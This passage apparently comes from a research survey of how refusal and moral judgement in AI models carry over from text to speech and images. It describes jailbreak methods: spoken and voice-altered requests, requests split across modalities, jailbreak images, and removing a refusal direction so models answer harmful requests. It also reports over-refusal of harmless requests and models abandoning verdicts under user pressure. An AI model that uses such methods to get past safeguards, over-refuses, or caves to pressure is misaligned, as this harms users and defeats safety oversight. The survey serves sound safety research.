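Trying many voices was the most successful attack, but it took about six times as long as using a story and succeeded only eight percentage points more often. The comparison is also uneven, because the story attack allowed one attempt and the voice attack allowed 20. Some of the voice variations also changed the language of the request, so the result isn't purely an effect of accent or emotion. An attacker with little time would do better with an ordinary piece of fiction, which is consistent with Chen and colleagues' view that methods from text remain a large part of the danger in speech.

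VoiceShield stopped nearly all the jailbreak prompts read aloud. It was much less effective against plain harmful requests, where more than half of those that had worked still did, and it had almost no effect against changes of voice. It may have learned to recognise the typical sound or wording of a jailbreak better than it recognises harm. It also nearly doubled the share of harmless requests that went unanswered.

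The cautionary instruction was far more effective, especially against changes to the voice and the recording. Since it added no new knowledge about sound, the models must often have had enough information to refuse and failed to act on it. But the instruction also made them refuse almost half of the harmless requests, which a person of good character wouldn't do. Only two of the 200 requests, harmless and harmful combined, were answered by all ten models, compared with 23 without the instruction. The instruction made the models more reluctant in general, but probably not much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

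None of these figures apply directly to commercial voice assistants. The taxonomy's experiments and the study of optimised sound used only open models. The evidence on closed models comes from OpenAI's tests, the GPT-4o results in *The Alignment Curse* and *Now You Hear Me*, and tests of Gemini models, including those by Kumar and colleagues and by Hughes and colleagues. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025.

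The closed-model results consistently show that a good text jailbreak still works when someone reads it aloud. The results for altered sound are less consistent. When Chen and colleagues gave the audio version of GPT-4o ten edited recordings of each JailbreakBench request, the average score was only 0.08. This is hard to reconcile with Kumar and colleagues' finding that an echo had a large effect on GPT-4o Audio, but the two studies used different requests and edits. Until someone tests the same edits on both sets of requests, it is hard to say whether altered sound is a general weakness of such models or only works for certain subjects.

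A commercial product may also have safeguards outside the model. In 2024, OpenAI ran a moderation classifier on transcripts of both sides of a voice conversation and used it to block some answers. Such a filter can catch a harmful answer however the attacker obtained it, including through a perturbation that no listener would understand. But it uses only the words, so it would treat a sobbing user and a cheerful one the same way if they said the same thing.

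## Whether refusal learned from text operates on images and speech

Most experiments on image and audio jailbreaks count how often the model answers. When refusals drop, these counts can't be used to tell whether the model failed to detect the harm in a picture or detected it too weakly to refuse. In 2026, several groups looked inside open models for the signal behind refusals and compared it across input types.

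### How to compute and test a refusal direction

A refusal direction is the difference between two averages. Researchers give a model harmful and harmless requests and record its activations at one layer, usually at the last position before the answer begins. If h is the activation vector, the direction is

v = (average h for harmful requests) − (average h for harmless requests)

Real activation vectors have thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose typed harmless requests average (1, 1) and typed harmful ones average (5, 4). Then v is (4, 3), which has length 5. The table shows what could happen to these averages when the same requests arrive as images.

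| What changes | Harmless average | Harmful average | Difference | Cosine with text direction | Relative length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 1) | (5, 4) | (4, 3) | 1 | 1 |
| Direction | (1, 1) | (6, 1) | (5, 0) | 0.8 | 1 |
| Length | (1, 1) | (3, 2.5) | (2, 1.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Drift | (4, −3) | (8, 0) | (4, 3) | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying the cosine by the relative length gives the share of the signal that remains along the text direction. This share is 0.8 when only the direction changes and 0.5 when only the length changes. Drift shifts every input by the same vector, here (3, −4), which is at right angles to v. The difference between harmful and harmless requests does not change, but the later layers receive vectors unlike those from text and may handle them differently.

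A direction found this way only shows a correlation. If the harmful requests were also more bluntly phrased, v would partly capture bluntness. To test whether the direction affects refusal, researchers change the activations and watch the result:

adding: h′ = h + αv

removing: h′ = h − ⟨h, r⟩r, where r = v/‖v‖

In the example, r is (0.8, 0.6). A request at (7, 4) has a component of 8 along r, and removing it leaves (0.6, −0.8), which has no component along r. The direction influences refusal if adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests, removing it makes the model answer harmful ones, and a random vector of the same size has neither effect.

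### A strong signal for whole requests and a shorter one for divided requests

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*, measured both direction and length in Qwen2.5-Omni 7B. They made 11 versions of 520 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. Some versions put the whole request in one modality, as plain text in an image or video or as synthetic speech. Others split it, with the context typed and the harmful core in another input.

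| Form of the request | Cosine with the text vector | Length relative to the text vector |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.941 | 0.948 |
| Speech | 0.974 | 1.007 |
| Video | 0.896 | 0.853 |
| Text combined with one of these | 0.73 to 0.86 | 0.45 to 0.72 |

When a whole request was spoken, the refusal vector was almost the same as for text. When the request was divided, the vector rotated by about 30 to 43 degrees and was a quarter to a half shorter. Wang and colleagues estimate that the vector's length accounted for 88.3% of the variation in signal strength and its direction accounted for 9.8%. Refusal rates also fell, from about 97% for whole requests to an average below 80% for divided ones.

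They also traced the signal through the network. When a request was divided, the signal reached about 95% of its strength for text by the twelfth layer, then fell abruptly and recovered only to about 70%. When the request was whole, the signal stayed above 90% in the later layers. The model therefore seems to detect the harm in a divided request and then partly lose the signal.

Wang and colleagues tested causation by adding the text vector to the activations for divided requests. The table gives averages for text combined with images, speech and video.

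| Strength of the added text vector | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9% | 95.2% |
| 0.02 | 91.9% | 93.7% |
| 0.05 | 94.5% | 80.0% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 38.8% |

A small push along the text vector restored many refusals with few side effects, but a larger one made the model refuse most harmless requests too. The vector that best fitted all the modalities together did only slightly better than the text vector, so the text vector already contained most of what the modalities share.

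Wang and colleagues then trained small networks to choose the strength for each input. This raised the average refusal rate for harmful requests from 69.9% to 91.2% across three models and eight collections of requests, but MiniCPM-o 2.6 refused slightly less often than before on one collection that combined three modalities.

The study attributes the weaker signal to mixing modalities. But like *Text2VLM*, it does not test the divided requests entirely as typed text, so dividing them may have caused some of the weakening.

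If the average vector is half its usual length, it could mean that every request produces half the usual signal, as the weak-signal hypothesis describes, or that half the requests produce the full signal and the rest produce none. In the second case, the model would be failing to connect the two parts of some requests, but refusing normally when it does connect them. The published averages don't distinguish between these cases.

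### Drift

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) emphasize drift more in *Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction*. They studied Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Qwen3-Omni 30B. Their refusal direction r is the difference between harmful typed requests that a model refused and those it answered. Both groups are harmful, which removes harmfulness as a source of confusion.

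The directions they computed separately for each modality were very similar, especially in the last layer. To measure drift, they paired each typed request with versions of it in other modalities and averaged the change in activation, d. They then removed the part of d that lay along the refusal direction:

g = d − (⟨d, r⟩ / ‖r‖²) r

The remainder, g, is at right angles to r, like the drift of (3, −4) in the example. When inputs had drifted further, refused and answered requests overlapped more along the refusal direction, and the models gave more harmful answers.

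Guo and colleagues then subtracted some of g from the activations, and harmful answers generally became rarer. This is more informative than adding a refusal vector, because g is at right angles to r, so subtracting it doesn't directly push the model towards refusal at that layer. The later layers moved the activations towards refusal, much further for harmful requests than for harmless ones.

The full method, ReGap, first subtracts a little of the drift, measures the resulting movement, and then chooses a stronger or weaker correction. The table compares it with simply adding the refusal direction. The harmful requests come from Omni-SafetyBench, and accuracy is measured on OmniBench, a test of questions about images and sound.

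| Model | Change to the activations | Harmful requests answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | None | 65.7% | 32.4% |
| | Refusal direction added | 3.3% | 15.0% |
| | Drift reduced | 20.8% | 34.8% |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | None | 64.1% | 47.8% |
| | Refusal direction added | 19.0% | 30.4% |
| | Drift reduced | 27.8% | 49.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni 30B | None | 54.5% | 48.8% |
| | Refusal direction added | 25.5% | 35.6% |
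| | Drift reduced | 27.5% | 49.6% |

Adding the refusal direction prevented more harmful answers than reducing drift did, but it badly damaged ordinary performance. Reducing drift left that performance intact, which suggests it restored an ability the models already had. It didn't always work, though. On MM-SafetyBench, it only lowered MiniCPM-o's rate of harmful answers from 69.8% to 65.4%.

The two studies disagree about whether image-only or mixed inputs are the bigger problem. Wang and colleagues found a strong signal when an image contained the whole request and a weak one for mixtures. Guo and colleagues found the largest drift for image-only inputs. Their unmodified models answered 82% to 86% of harmful requests in the image category, but only 13% to 43% in the category that combined all modalities. The type of image may explain the disagreement, since Wang and colleagues used images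 that contained only plain writing. The studies also used different models and scoring, and Guo and colleagues counted only requests that the model had understood.

Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026), in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*, tested whether the direction of the vector a defence subtracts matters, or whether any vector of the same size would work as well. They tested five open models at three layers each, using requests that the model had refused as text. At one layer of LLaVA-1.5 7B, adding a jailbreak image cut the refusal rate from 100% to 15.9%. Subtracting the average shift that harmless images cause raised it to 61.9%, while subtracting a random vector of the same size left it at 15.9%. The image shift clearly outperformed the random vector in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and layer.

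Jailbreak images and harmless ones moved the activations in nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities between 0.75 and 0.99. At the LLaVA layer just described, jailbreak images moved them further. An ordinary photograph may therefore weaken refusal slightly through the same mechanism, which would fit earlier reports that even blank images can lead models to answer harmful questions.

The size of the benefit is much less certain than its existence. Yin and colleagues identified refusals by looking for standard refusal phrases at the start of an answer. When they used a language model as the judge instead, 81% to 95% of the answers counted as refusals before any correction, and the average gain fell from 41 percentage points to 8.

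No single defence was best for every family of models. On Qwen2.5-VL, a typed instruction to ignore the image worked better than subtracting any direction. The directions also didn't transfer between LLaVA-1.5 13B and Pixtral 12B, although their activation vectors have the same number of dimensions. The cosine similarity between their image shifts was at most 0.038, and using one model's shift on the other restored almost no refusals. This fits Gupta and colleagues' point that unrelated models store similar information in different directions. Refusal may work similarly across many models, but researchers have to locate it separately in each.

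### Strengthening the text direction without refusing everything

In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) asked whether a refusal direction computed only from text could protect a model that receives images and video. Arditi and colleagues had earlier made text models stop refusing by suppressing the refusal direction, whereas D'Incà and colleagues strengthened it.

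The first attempt amplified each activation's existing component along the refusal direction. In most layers, the models then refused unsafe images more often than harmless ones, so the direction learned from text did carry over to images. But the models also refused many harmless images, including 96.4% of them at one layer of Gemma 3. Activations for all kinds of images had a large component along the refusal direction, so amplifying it had much the same effect on a picture of a kitchen as on a picture of a weapon.

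Their method, MARS, subtracts the average activation for randomly coloured images, which show nothing safe or dangerous, from a picture's activation, so that the result better reflects the picture's content. MARS then strengthens refusal only if the corrected activation already points towards it, and limits the size of the change. The table shows how often five models refused to describe unsafe and harmless pictures, and their accuracy on MMMU, a test of academic questions with images.

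| Model | Unsafe images refused, before and after | Harmless images refused, after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2%, 43.3% | 1.3% | 39.8%, 39.8% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2%, 68.1% | 7.3% | 50.1%, 50.1% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2%, 70.4% | 10.3% | 51.3%, 51.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2%, 78.5% | 2.2% | 50.8%, 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9%, 51.1% | 0.6% | 50.8%, 38.2% |

Without the correction for images, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of harmless pictures and InternVL refused 63.9%. The text direction also increased refusals of video jailbreaks, from 28.8% to 88.2% for Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% for InternVL. The method reduced Qwen3.5's accuracy on MMMU by about a quarter.

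A higher refusal rate on the picture test shows that the text direction can control a model's response to images, but it isn't always an improvement in judgement. Describing a violent photograph can be reasonable, for instance when a moderator or a blind user asks for it. The test therefore measures something slightly different from resistance to jailbreaks.

D'Incà and colleagues' finding that images lie towards refusal seems to conflict with the audit by Yin and colleagues, which found that the text refusal direction overlapped with the shift caused by an image at all 15 combinations of model and layer, with an average cosine of 0.35. Yin and colleagues don't say which way their direction points, but subtracting it tended to restore refusals, so it presumably runs from refusal to compliance. If so, adding an image would move a model partly towards complying. The two studies used different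 models, and D'Incà and colleagues measured where images lie, while Yin and colleagues measured how far an image moves the activations for a particular request. A cosine of 0.35 also means that only about 12% of the squared length of the image shift lies along the refusal direction, so most of the shift has to do with something else.

### Speech and the limits of reading a signal

Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, tested where in a model refusal of spoken requests depends on the refusal direction. They paired each of 588 harmful requests with a harmless one on a related subject and had a synthetic voice read them to five open models. They then removed the direction at one place at a time, either where the audio system joins the language model or at a layer inside the language model.

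Their measure, G, compares the probability that an answer begins with a typical refusal word, such as "Sorry", with the probability that it begins with a typical word of agreement, such as "Sure":

G = log(total probability of refusal openings) − log(total probability of agreeing openings)

For harmful spoken requests, Qwen2.5-Omni 7B had an average G of 6.85, so refusal openings were typically about 940 times as likely as agreeing ones. Removing the direction at a layer just past the middle of the language model lowered G to −0.25, which made agreement slightly more likely than refusal. Removing the corresponding direction where the audio enters changed G by only 0.013. Removing random directions had almost no effect in either place.

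The best evidence that the refusal came from text is that Foo and Lee computed a direction from typed requests, removed it while the model was processing speech, and got 99% of the effect of removing the direction computed from speech. Removing the speech direction while the model was processing text had 73% of the effect of removing the text direction. The two directions had a cosine of 0.76, so they overlap heavily but are not identical. Rewording the spoken requests preserved 75% of the effect, so shared wording cannot fully explain it. The model may still form something like a transcript and apply its text refusals to that, as Billa's results would suggest.

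The study also shows that a layer can contain a readable signal that refusal hardly depends on. At an early layer, the direction separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, but removing it there changed G by only 0.10, about a seventieth of the effect at the later layer. Removing the directions from eight consecutive layers together had a large effect, possibly because later layers can repair a loss in a single layer. Foo and Lee therefore claim to show only where the opening of the answer depends on the direction, not where the model computes refusal.

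Even a large effect on the opening didn't always lead to a harmful answer. G fell by a similar amount in all four models, but the removal turned 75% of Qwen2.5-Omni's refusals into harmful answers, 49% of Voxtral's, 10% of Ultravox's and none of DeSTA2.5's. Refusal in Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 may depend on more than one direction at one layer, or these models may have started with a larger margin.

The harmless requests came from templates and the harmful ones didn't, so the direction evidently reflected partly phrasing and not only harm. When Foo and Lee recomputed it with naturally worded harmless requests, the drop in G shrank from 7.10 to 1.79, though the later layer still mattered far more than the early one. All the speech was synthetic, so the results don't cover human speakers or the pleading or commanding voices that can make some jailbreaks more effective.

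### Which hypothesis fits best

In most of the open models that these groups tested, a direction computed from typed requests also controls responses to speech, images and video. This is hard to reconcile with the form hypothesis, which says that refusal is tied to text as a form of input.

The meaning hypothesis fits the results for clear speech and for requests written out in full in images. In Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, the refusal vectors for both had nearly the same direction and length as the vector for text. A model can therefore apply the refusal it learned from text to another modality at almost full strength when the whole request is in that modality.

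The weak-signal hypothesis fits better for divided requests and many pictures, because the refusal direction is still there, refusals become rarer without disappearing, and a modest push towards refusal restores many of them. But such a push would probably increase refusals whatever the original problem was, just as it makes models refuse harmless requests. The drift experiments are stronger evidence, because they restored refusals without adding any. They also suggest a change to the hypothesis, which is that in some cases the signal may be strong enough, but drift stops the later layers from responding to it properly.

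An open prediction is that models should stop refusing borderline requests before blatant ones. Researchers could test it by measuring the refusal signal for each request in text, then moving part of each request into an image and checking whether the model answers those with the weakest signals and still refuses the rest.

The main measurements in these studies come from meaningful inputs, such as written words, recognisable pictures and intelligible speech, so they can't show whether the optimised images of 2023 suppressed only the model's refusal and left its recognition of harm intact. Yin and colleagues assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defence and leave images optimised to evade it for future work. They point out that an attacker who knew the direction the defence subtracts could look for an image that causes little shift along it, and the subtraction would then do little.

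All the models were open, so the results may not hold for frontier systems, which may have more safety training with images and sound.

Refusal is only one expression of character. An assistant could refuse the same requests in every modality and still judge a moral dilemma differently when it sees the people involved, or become colder when a user speaks instead of typing. A refusal direction gives little evidence about either change, because researchers derive it from requests where the main question is whether to help.

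## Whether moral judgement and personality stay the same when the input is an image

A user might send an assistant a photograph of a man sitting on the pavement with a bleeding hand and type, "I'm late for an interview. Should I stop?" A good answer depends on how the assistant weighs the man's injury against the user's plans. Counting refusals would not measure this, because the assistant has no reason to refuse.

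A model could keep refusing out of habit while its wider moral judgement changes with the form of the input. It could also stop refusing even though its judgement hasn't changed, as may have happened when Llama 4 Scout added warnings to the harmful instructions it gave. Researchers therefore have to ask models for moral judgements directly.

### One dilemma in three forms

In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a program that generates moral dilemmas and presents each one in three forms. In the text form, the model receives a typed description. In the image form, it receives a picture in the style of a simple video game, with the description written inside it. In the caption form, the model first describes that picture and transcribes the writing, then decides using only these two texts. The model can answer only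 yes or no.

The program can change one feature of a dilemma at a time. It varies how many people an action saves and how many it kills, who those people are, whether the decision-maker uses direct physical force, whether the decision-maker benefits, and whether the harm is a means or a side effect. For example, a man's death is a means if someone pushes him in front of a runaway trolley to stop it, but a side effect if someone diverts the trolley onto a track where he is standing. People tend to judge harm as a side effect less harshly.

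The researchers generated 84,240 examples from 23 dilemmas and tested six models: LLaVA-1.6 34B, Qwen3-VL 8B and 32B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The first test varied the number of lives at stake. In text, the Llama model chose to act about 10% of the time when ten people would die for each one saved, and about 60% of the time when ten would be saved for each one who died. With images, it acted 30% to 35% of the time regardless of the numbers. Captions gave nearly the same results as text for most models. Qwen3-VL 8B also lost much of its sensitivity to numbers with images, while the larger Qwen model lost less and Gemini kept nearly all of it.

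LLaVA acted about 10% of the time with text and nearly always with images. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that images bypass its safety training. But LLaVA had hardly responded to the numbers in text either, and a model that tends to answer yes to questions about pictures could produce the same result without any moral view. Phrasing some of the questions so that "no" meant acting would help distinguish these explanations.

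### Intended harm and self-benefit

The researchers measured the effect of the other features in log-odds. If p is the probability that a model chooses to act, then

log-odds = log(p / (1 − p))

The log-odds of acting are 0 when the probability of acting, p, is 50%, negative when p is lower and positive when it is higher. With text input, making the harm a means instead of a side effect lowered the Llama model's log-odds by 0.42. If the model would otherwise act half the time, its odds of acting are 1 to 1. The change multiplies those odds by e^(−0.42), or about 0.66, so the probability of acting falls to 0.66/1.66, or about 40%.

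The table gives the published changes in log-odds, with the probability each would produce from a starting point of 50%.

| Model and feature | Text | Caption | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B, harm as a means | −0.42 (39.7%) | −0.24 (44.0%) | +0.06 (51.5%) |
| GPT-4o mini, harm as a means | not significant | −0.02 (49.5%) | +0.15 (53.7%) |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B, benefit to the decision-maker | −0.17 (45.8%) | −0.05 (48.8%) | +0.46 (61.3%) |

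In text, the Llama model was more reluctant to act when acting meant using someone as a means, but this reluctance disappeared with images. LLaVA went from slightly avoiding actions that benefited the decision-maker in text to clearly favouring them with images, and the Qwen models moved in a similar direction.

The size of these effects depends on how often the model already acted. If LLaVA already acted 95% of the time, a change of +0.46 would raise that only to 96.8%. LLaVA nearly always acted in the image version of the number test, so its apparent selfishness may have made little difference to its decisions.

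Gemini's results were about the same in all three forms, but it was more likely than the other models to act for the decision-maker's gain. A model can therefore show the same questionable value in every modality.

### The caption as a control

A caption puts most of what a scene shows into words, though it loses some visual detail and is longer and less tidy than the original description. These differences don't explain the whole change in decisions, most of which came with the image itself. For the Llama model, the effect of intended harm moved by 0.18 between text and caption and by another 0.30 between caption and image. For LLaVA and self-benefit, the two steps were 0.12 and 0.51.

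The captioning instruction weakens this comparison. It required the model to set out the consequences and the moral conflict, which gave the model a chance to think about the dilemma before deciding. The model had no such chance in the image or text forms. This difference could have widened the gap between caption and image, but it can't explain the whole gap between text and image.

The image contained both the scene and the written dilemma. The scene may have distracted the model, or the model may use written facts less well when they appear in an image. Testing the model with an image of the same text on a blank background would distinguish between these explanations.

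The models' transcriptions usually matched the writing closely, so misreading explains little of the main results. The exception is a set of trolley problems, where the average match was 67% for GPT-4o mini and 84% for the Llama model, partly because the models sometimes refused to transcribe. The researchers replaced refused transcriptions with the correct text, which gave the caption form a further advantage.

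Yang and colleagues compare a model's judgements from text to slow, deliberate thought in people, and its judgements from images to fast intuition. This is only an analogy, because their main evidence is a set of one-word answers.

### Preferences between groups

In text, the models strongly preferred saving humans over animals, by about 0.9 in log-odds. They also favoured the young over the old, civilians over criminals, women over men and the poor over the rich. These preferences were weaker with captions and nearly disappeared with images.

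Many people would think it fairer for a model to give a man and a woman an equal chance of rescue, so this flattening isn't always a loss. Treating a person and a sheep alike, or ignoring the difference between one death and ten, is harder to defend. The flattening affected nearly all the preferences, good and bad, so it looks more like reduced attention to who is in the dilemma than a new commitment to equality.

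Another experiment seems to contradict this. The researchers trained a simple statistical model to predict each vision-language model's decisions in the trolley problem, then estimated how much each kind of information contributed. For Qwen3-VL 8B, the share due to the people's characteristics rose from 58% with captions to 95% with images, and the share due to numbers fell from about 22% to below 5%.

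Both results could be right because the figures are shares of a total. If numbers lose almost all their influence, the share for characteristics can grow even if their influence shrinks too. The trolley experiment also counted combinations of characteristics, such as being both female and a doctor, and these mattered most with images. Some combinations could still affect the decision even if the average preference for women or for doctors was close to zero.

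Gemini is a small example of a model's refusals changing without much change in its wider judgement. On the trolley problems, its refusal rate fell from 0.55% in text to 0.06% with images, or from about 56 refusals to about six among 10,240 questions. Yang and colleagues treat this as a collapse of its safety mechanisms, though refusals were already rare and they had turned off Gemini's adjustable safety filters. In the separate test of numbers, Gemini's judgement hardly changed with images.

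### Verdicts under pressure

An image might change a moral verdict because the verdict was never very stable. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how stable models' moral verdicts are in *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?*, which covers 23 open models from the Qwen, InternVL, LLaVA and Gemma families. They used pairs of images and text from Moralise, a benchmark of personal, interpersonal and societal questions with verdicts from human experts. Each model first judged whether the behaviour was acceptable, answering with a single letter. The researchers then applied five kinds of pressure that were meant to leave the moral facts unchanged. For instance, calling a refugee a thief doesn't make it acceptable to take away her children and leave them without care.

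The table gives the average share of verdicts that changed, calculated from the published averages for the three kinds of question.

| Kind of pressure | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Forcing the start of the model's answer | 62.8% |
| A user who repeatedly disagrees, for up to five turns | 59.1% |
| A false justification in the typed text | 42.5% |
| A false justification written in the image | 24.7% |
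| A tick or a cross added to the image | 12.5% |

The overall average was 40.3%. A false justification changed far more verdicts when it was in the typed text than in the image. This resembles the Cisco result for jailbreaks, where moving a whole prompt into an image usually made it less effective.

LLaVA-1.5 7B changed only 3% to 5% of its verdicts in response to writing in an image, but about 91% when a user kept disagreeing. Liu and colleagues think the older LLaVA models ignored changes to the images because they couldn't perceive them well.

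Larger models didn't always give in less often when a user disagreed. Gemma 3 gave in on about 78% of questions at its smallest size and 90% at its largest. In the InternVL3 family, the rate fell from about 51% to 14% as model size increased. The effect of size therefore seems to depend on how developers train the model.

The 40.3% figure combines different kinds of failure. Forcing the start of an answer dictates some of the model's own words, so the result may show more about how a model continues text than about its values. The measure also counts any change of verdict, including from wrong to right. A model that has to answer with one letter can't say that a case is close or that new information would matter.

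Simple remedies helped only a little. Reminding the models of their safety policies restored 21.6% of the changed verdicts, and asking them to review and correct their answers restored 37.6%.

Typed pressure changed more verdicts than altered images did, so when a model changes its verdict about an image, the cause isn't necessarily specific to images. However, this study can't show whether the same models would be more consistent with text alone, because every question included an image.

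### Using the evidence that people use

A model can reach the same moral verdict as a person but base it on the wrong evidence. In *MM-SCALE*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2026) paired each of 8,444 generated images with several possible actions, 21,977 in all. Annotators in the United States and Britain rated each action from 1 (unacceptable) to 5 (acceptable) and recorded whether their verdict depended on the words, the image or both. It depended at least partly on the image in about 82% of cases.

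Accepting an opened bottle of water from an older stranger sounds risky when described in words alone, but the image shows an overheated person and a concerned older adult in a public place in daylight, and the annotators rated the action as neutral. Another action paired with the same image, pressuring someone into drinking from an opened bottle, is wrong whatever the image shows.

The main test checks whether a model puts two actions for the same image in the same order as the annotators did, using pairs whose average ratings differ by at least one point. Guessing would score 50%. Three open models and three commercial ones (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) scored between 53% and 62%, depending on the prompt. The annotators also disagreed with each other, but they scored 71.8% when each was compared with the other two.

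Asking the models to reason first didn't reliably help. It led some of them to use fewer points on the scale, so more actions got the same rating. Claude Opus 4.7 gave its two most common ratings 63% of the time without reasoning and 79% with it.

Park and colleagues then used another model to judge what each explanation relied on. An explanation that described the image counted as relying on it only if the verdict also depended on the image. Where people had relied at least partly on the image, 54% to 79% of the models' explanations relied on the words alone or on no clear evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest rate, at 78.9%, although it almost never invented visual details.

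The judging model agreed with people on only 71.5% of a sample of 200 explanations, so these rates are approximate. In a more direct test, which supports them, the researchers replaced the image with a grey patch and asked for a new rating. The rating often stayed the same, even when the original explanation had seemed to depend on the image.

The models tested on *MM-SCALE* seem to make too little use of images, whereas images considerably changed the decisions of Yang and colleagues' models. This is probably because *MM-SCALE* gives the action as typed text, so a model can rely on that and ignore much of the picture. Yang and colleagues' image version put the whole dilemma inside the picture, with no typed description. Both results would make sense if models reason about moral questions mainly from typed words and do so less well when they have to get the facts from an image.

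### A personality learned from text

Personality traits learned from text also appear to extend to images. In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B on written dialogues, using 10,000 for each high or low level of five personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness. Subtracting the original model's weights from those of a trained copy gives a personality vector, which is a change to the weights, unlike a refusal direction.

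They then added these vectors to the language model inside a vision-language model built on the same Llama model:

θ_new = θ_base + 0.6 φ_vision + 1.4 φ_trait

Here θ_base is the original weights, φ_vision is the change that vision training made to them, and φ_trait is the personality vector. The encoder and projector stayed the same. The calculation used a merging method that reduces conflicts between φ_vision and φ_trait.

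The researchers showed the resulting models 200 photographs liked by people with known personality scores, and asked the models how each scene made them feel. For each trait, ten annotators compared the answers of the high-scoring and low-scoring versions of the model and chose the one that was more favourable to the photograph. The models tended to favour pictures that matched their assigned personality.

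The dialogues contained no images, so a trait learned only from text affected how the model responded to pictures. This is perhaps not very surprising, because the same language model writes every answer. The vectors also contain more than the intended trait. Subtracting a vector for low openness from the text model should have made it more open, but its openness score fell from 4.24 to 3.44 out of 5, and the other four traits showed the same pattern. Comparing high and low versions reduces this problem, because both contain whatever the vectors have in common.

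Having a favourable impression of a photograph is also different from holding a moral value. Agreeableness is the trait closest to a moral value, and in text a model with very low agreeableness wrote about using people and then discarding them. The picture test doesn't measure whether that model would also give a crueller answer about the man with the bleeding hand.

### What a persona leaves unchanged

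Chen (2026), in *Telling Is Not Seeing*, asked whether describing a person to a model makes it respond to pictures as that person would. In one test, 14 models had to name the object in a photograph. The photograph was either blurred, or clear but accompanied by a prompt describing the model as having poor eyesight, to a degree that matched the blur.

Blurring the photographs made every model less accurate, and seven of them lost about as much accuracy as people did. Describing poor eyesight made the models report less confidence, but it did not change the answers of any of the 14, including Claude Opus 5.5. At the worst eyesight described, people could only guess, but the models still named 84% to 98% of the objects correctly.

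Chen found the same thing inside three open models. The object's identity was as easy to read from their activations with the description as without it, while real blur removed most of that information. As a check, Chen told the models to name a different object, which changed most of their answers, and the activations reflected it.

A persona did change answers when the model had information about what sort of answer to give. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was told that it was reading as a particular person with low vision, it stopped copying sentences at about the print size that the person's eye test would suggest. This happened for 50 of 56 people. A young-adult persona also made Gemini much more likely to give the wrong answers that people give to visual illusions. Chen attributes this to what the model had learned about how illusions fool people, because a persona should not change how the model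 perceives the image.

These results are compatible with the personality experiment. An extravert and an introvert can recognise the same party and feel differently about it. Similarly, a good assistant and a malicious one should both recognise a weapon in a photograph but respond to it differently. However, Chen's personas describe human viewers, not the assistant's own values. The limited practical lesson is that changing a model's personality with words probably won't fix a failure to perceive danger in a picture.

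### How much of this is character

Each of these studies measures only part of a model's character. A yes-or-no verdict on a trolley problem shows which facts influenced one decision, but not whether the model would treat a frightened user kindly or admit a mistake.

Yang and colleagues provide the best evidence that presenting a dilemma as an image changes a model's moral judgement. The weaker response to numbers and the flatter preferences fit a version of the weak-signal hypothesis in which morally relevant facts have less influence when they are shown in an image. But a weaker signal should bring an effect closer to zero, not reverse it, so the hypothesis doesn't explain why LLaVA came to favour actions that benefited the decision-maker. The results for Gemini and the larger Qwen model suggest that the problem can be avoided.

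None of the five studies tested whether training for a stable character makes judgement more consistent across modalities. Two of them included Claude models, but neither compared a model that had such training with an otherwise identical one that hadn't. Therefore, neither Claude Opus 4.7's neglect of images in *MM-SCALE* nor Claude Opus 5.5's steady recognition shows whether character training works.

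A proper test would compare two such models on the same dilemmas, each presented in three forms: as typed text, as plain writing in an image, and as a pictured scene with typed text beside it. It would collect the models' reasons and advice as well as their verdicts. In open models, researchers could also measure whether the image moves the activations along the Assistant Axis. This would help show whether the model's character had shifted or the model had only missed some of the facts.

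## Training that tries to carry safe behaviour into images and audio

A developer who wants a model to refuse harmful requests in every modality could train it to refuse them in text and hope that this carries over, since images and audio pass through the same language model. The developer could also add safety examples that contain images, or make harmful answers difficult to produce whatever the input. Researchers tried all three approaches in 2024. Later studies have examined how training removes refusals and how deeply models learn new ones.

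### Safety examples with images

Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, first tested whether learning to talk about pictures weakens a language model's refusals. They gave the same typed requests, without pictures, to language models and to the vision-language models built on them. Vicuna 7B failed to refuse 9.5% of the unsafe questions in XSTest, while LLaVA-1.5 7B, which is built on it, failed to refuse 26.5%. Llama 2 Chat refused every plain request in AdvBench, but MiniGPT-v2, which is built on it, failed to refuse 19.04%.

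Harmful material in the training data was part of the cause. A safety classifier flagged 247 of LLaVA's training examples, but retraining without them lowered its XSTest rate only from 26.5% to 22.5%. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) reports that later research attributes the problem mainly to a bias towards compliance that comes from training on instructions about images.

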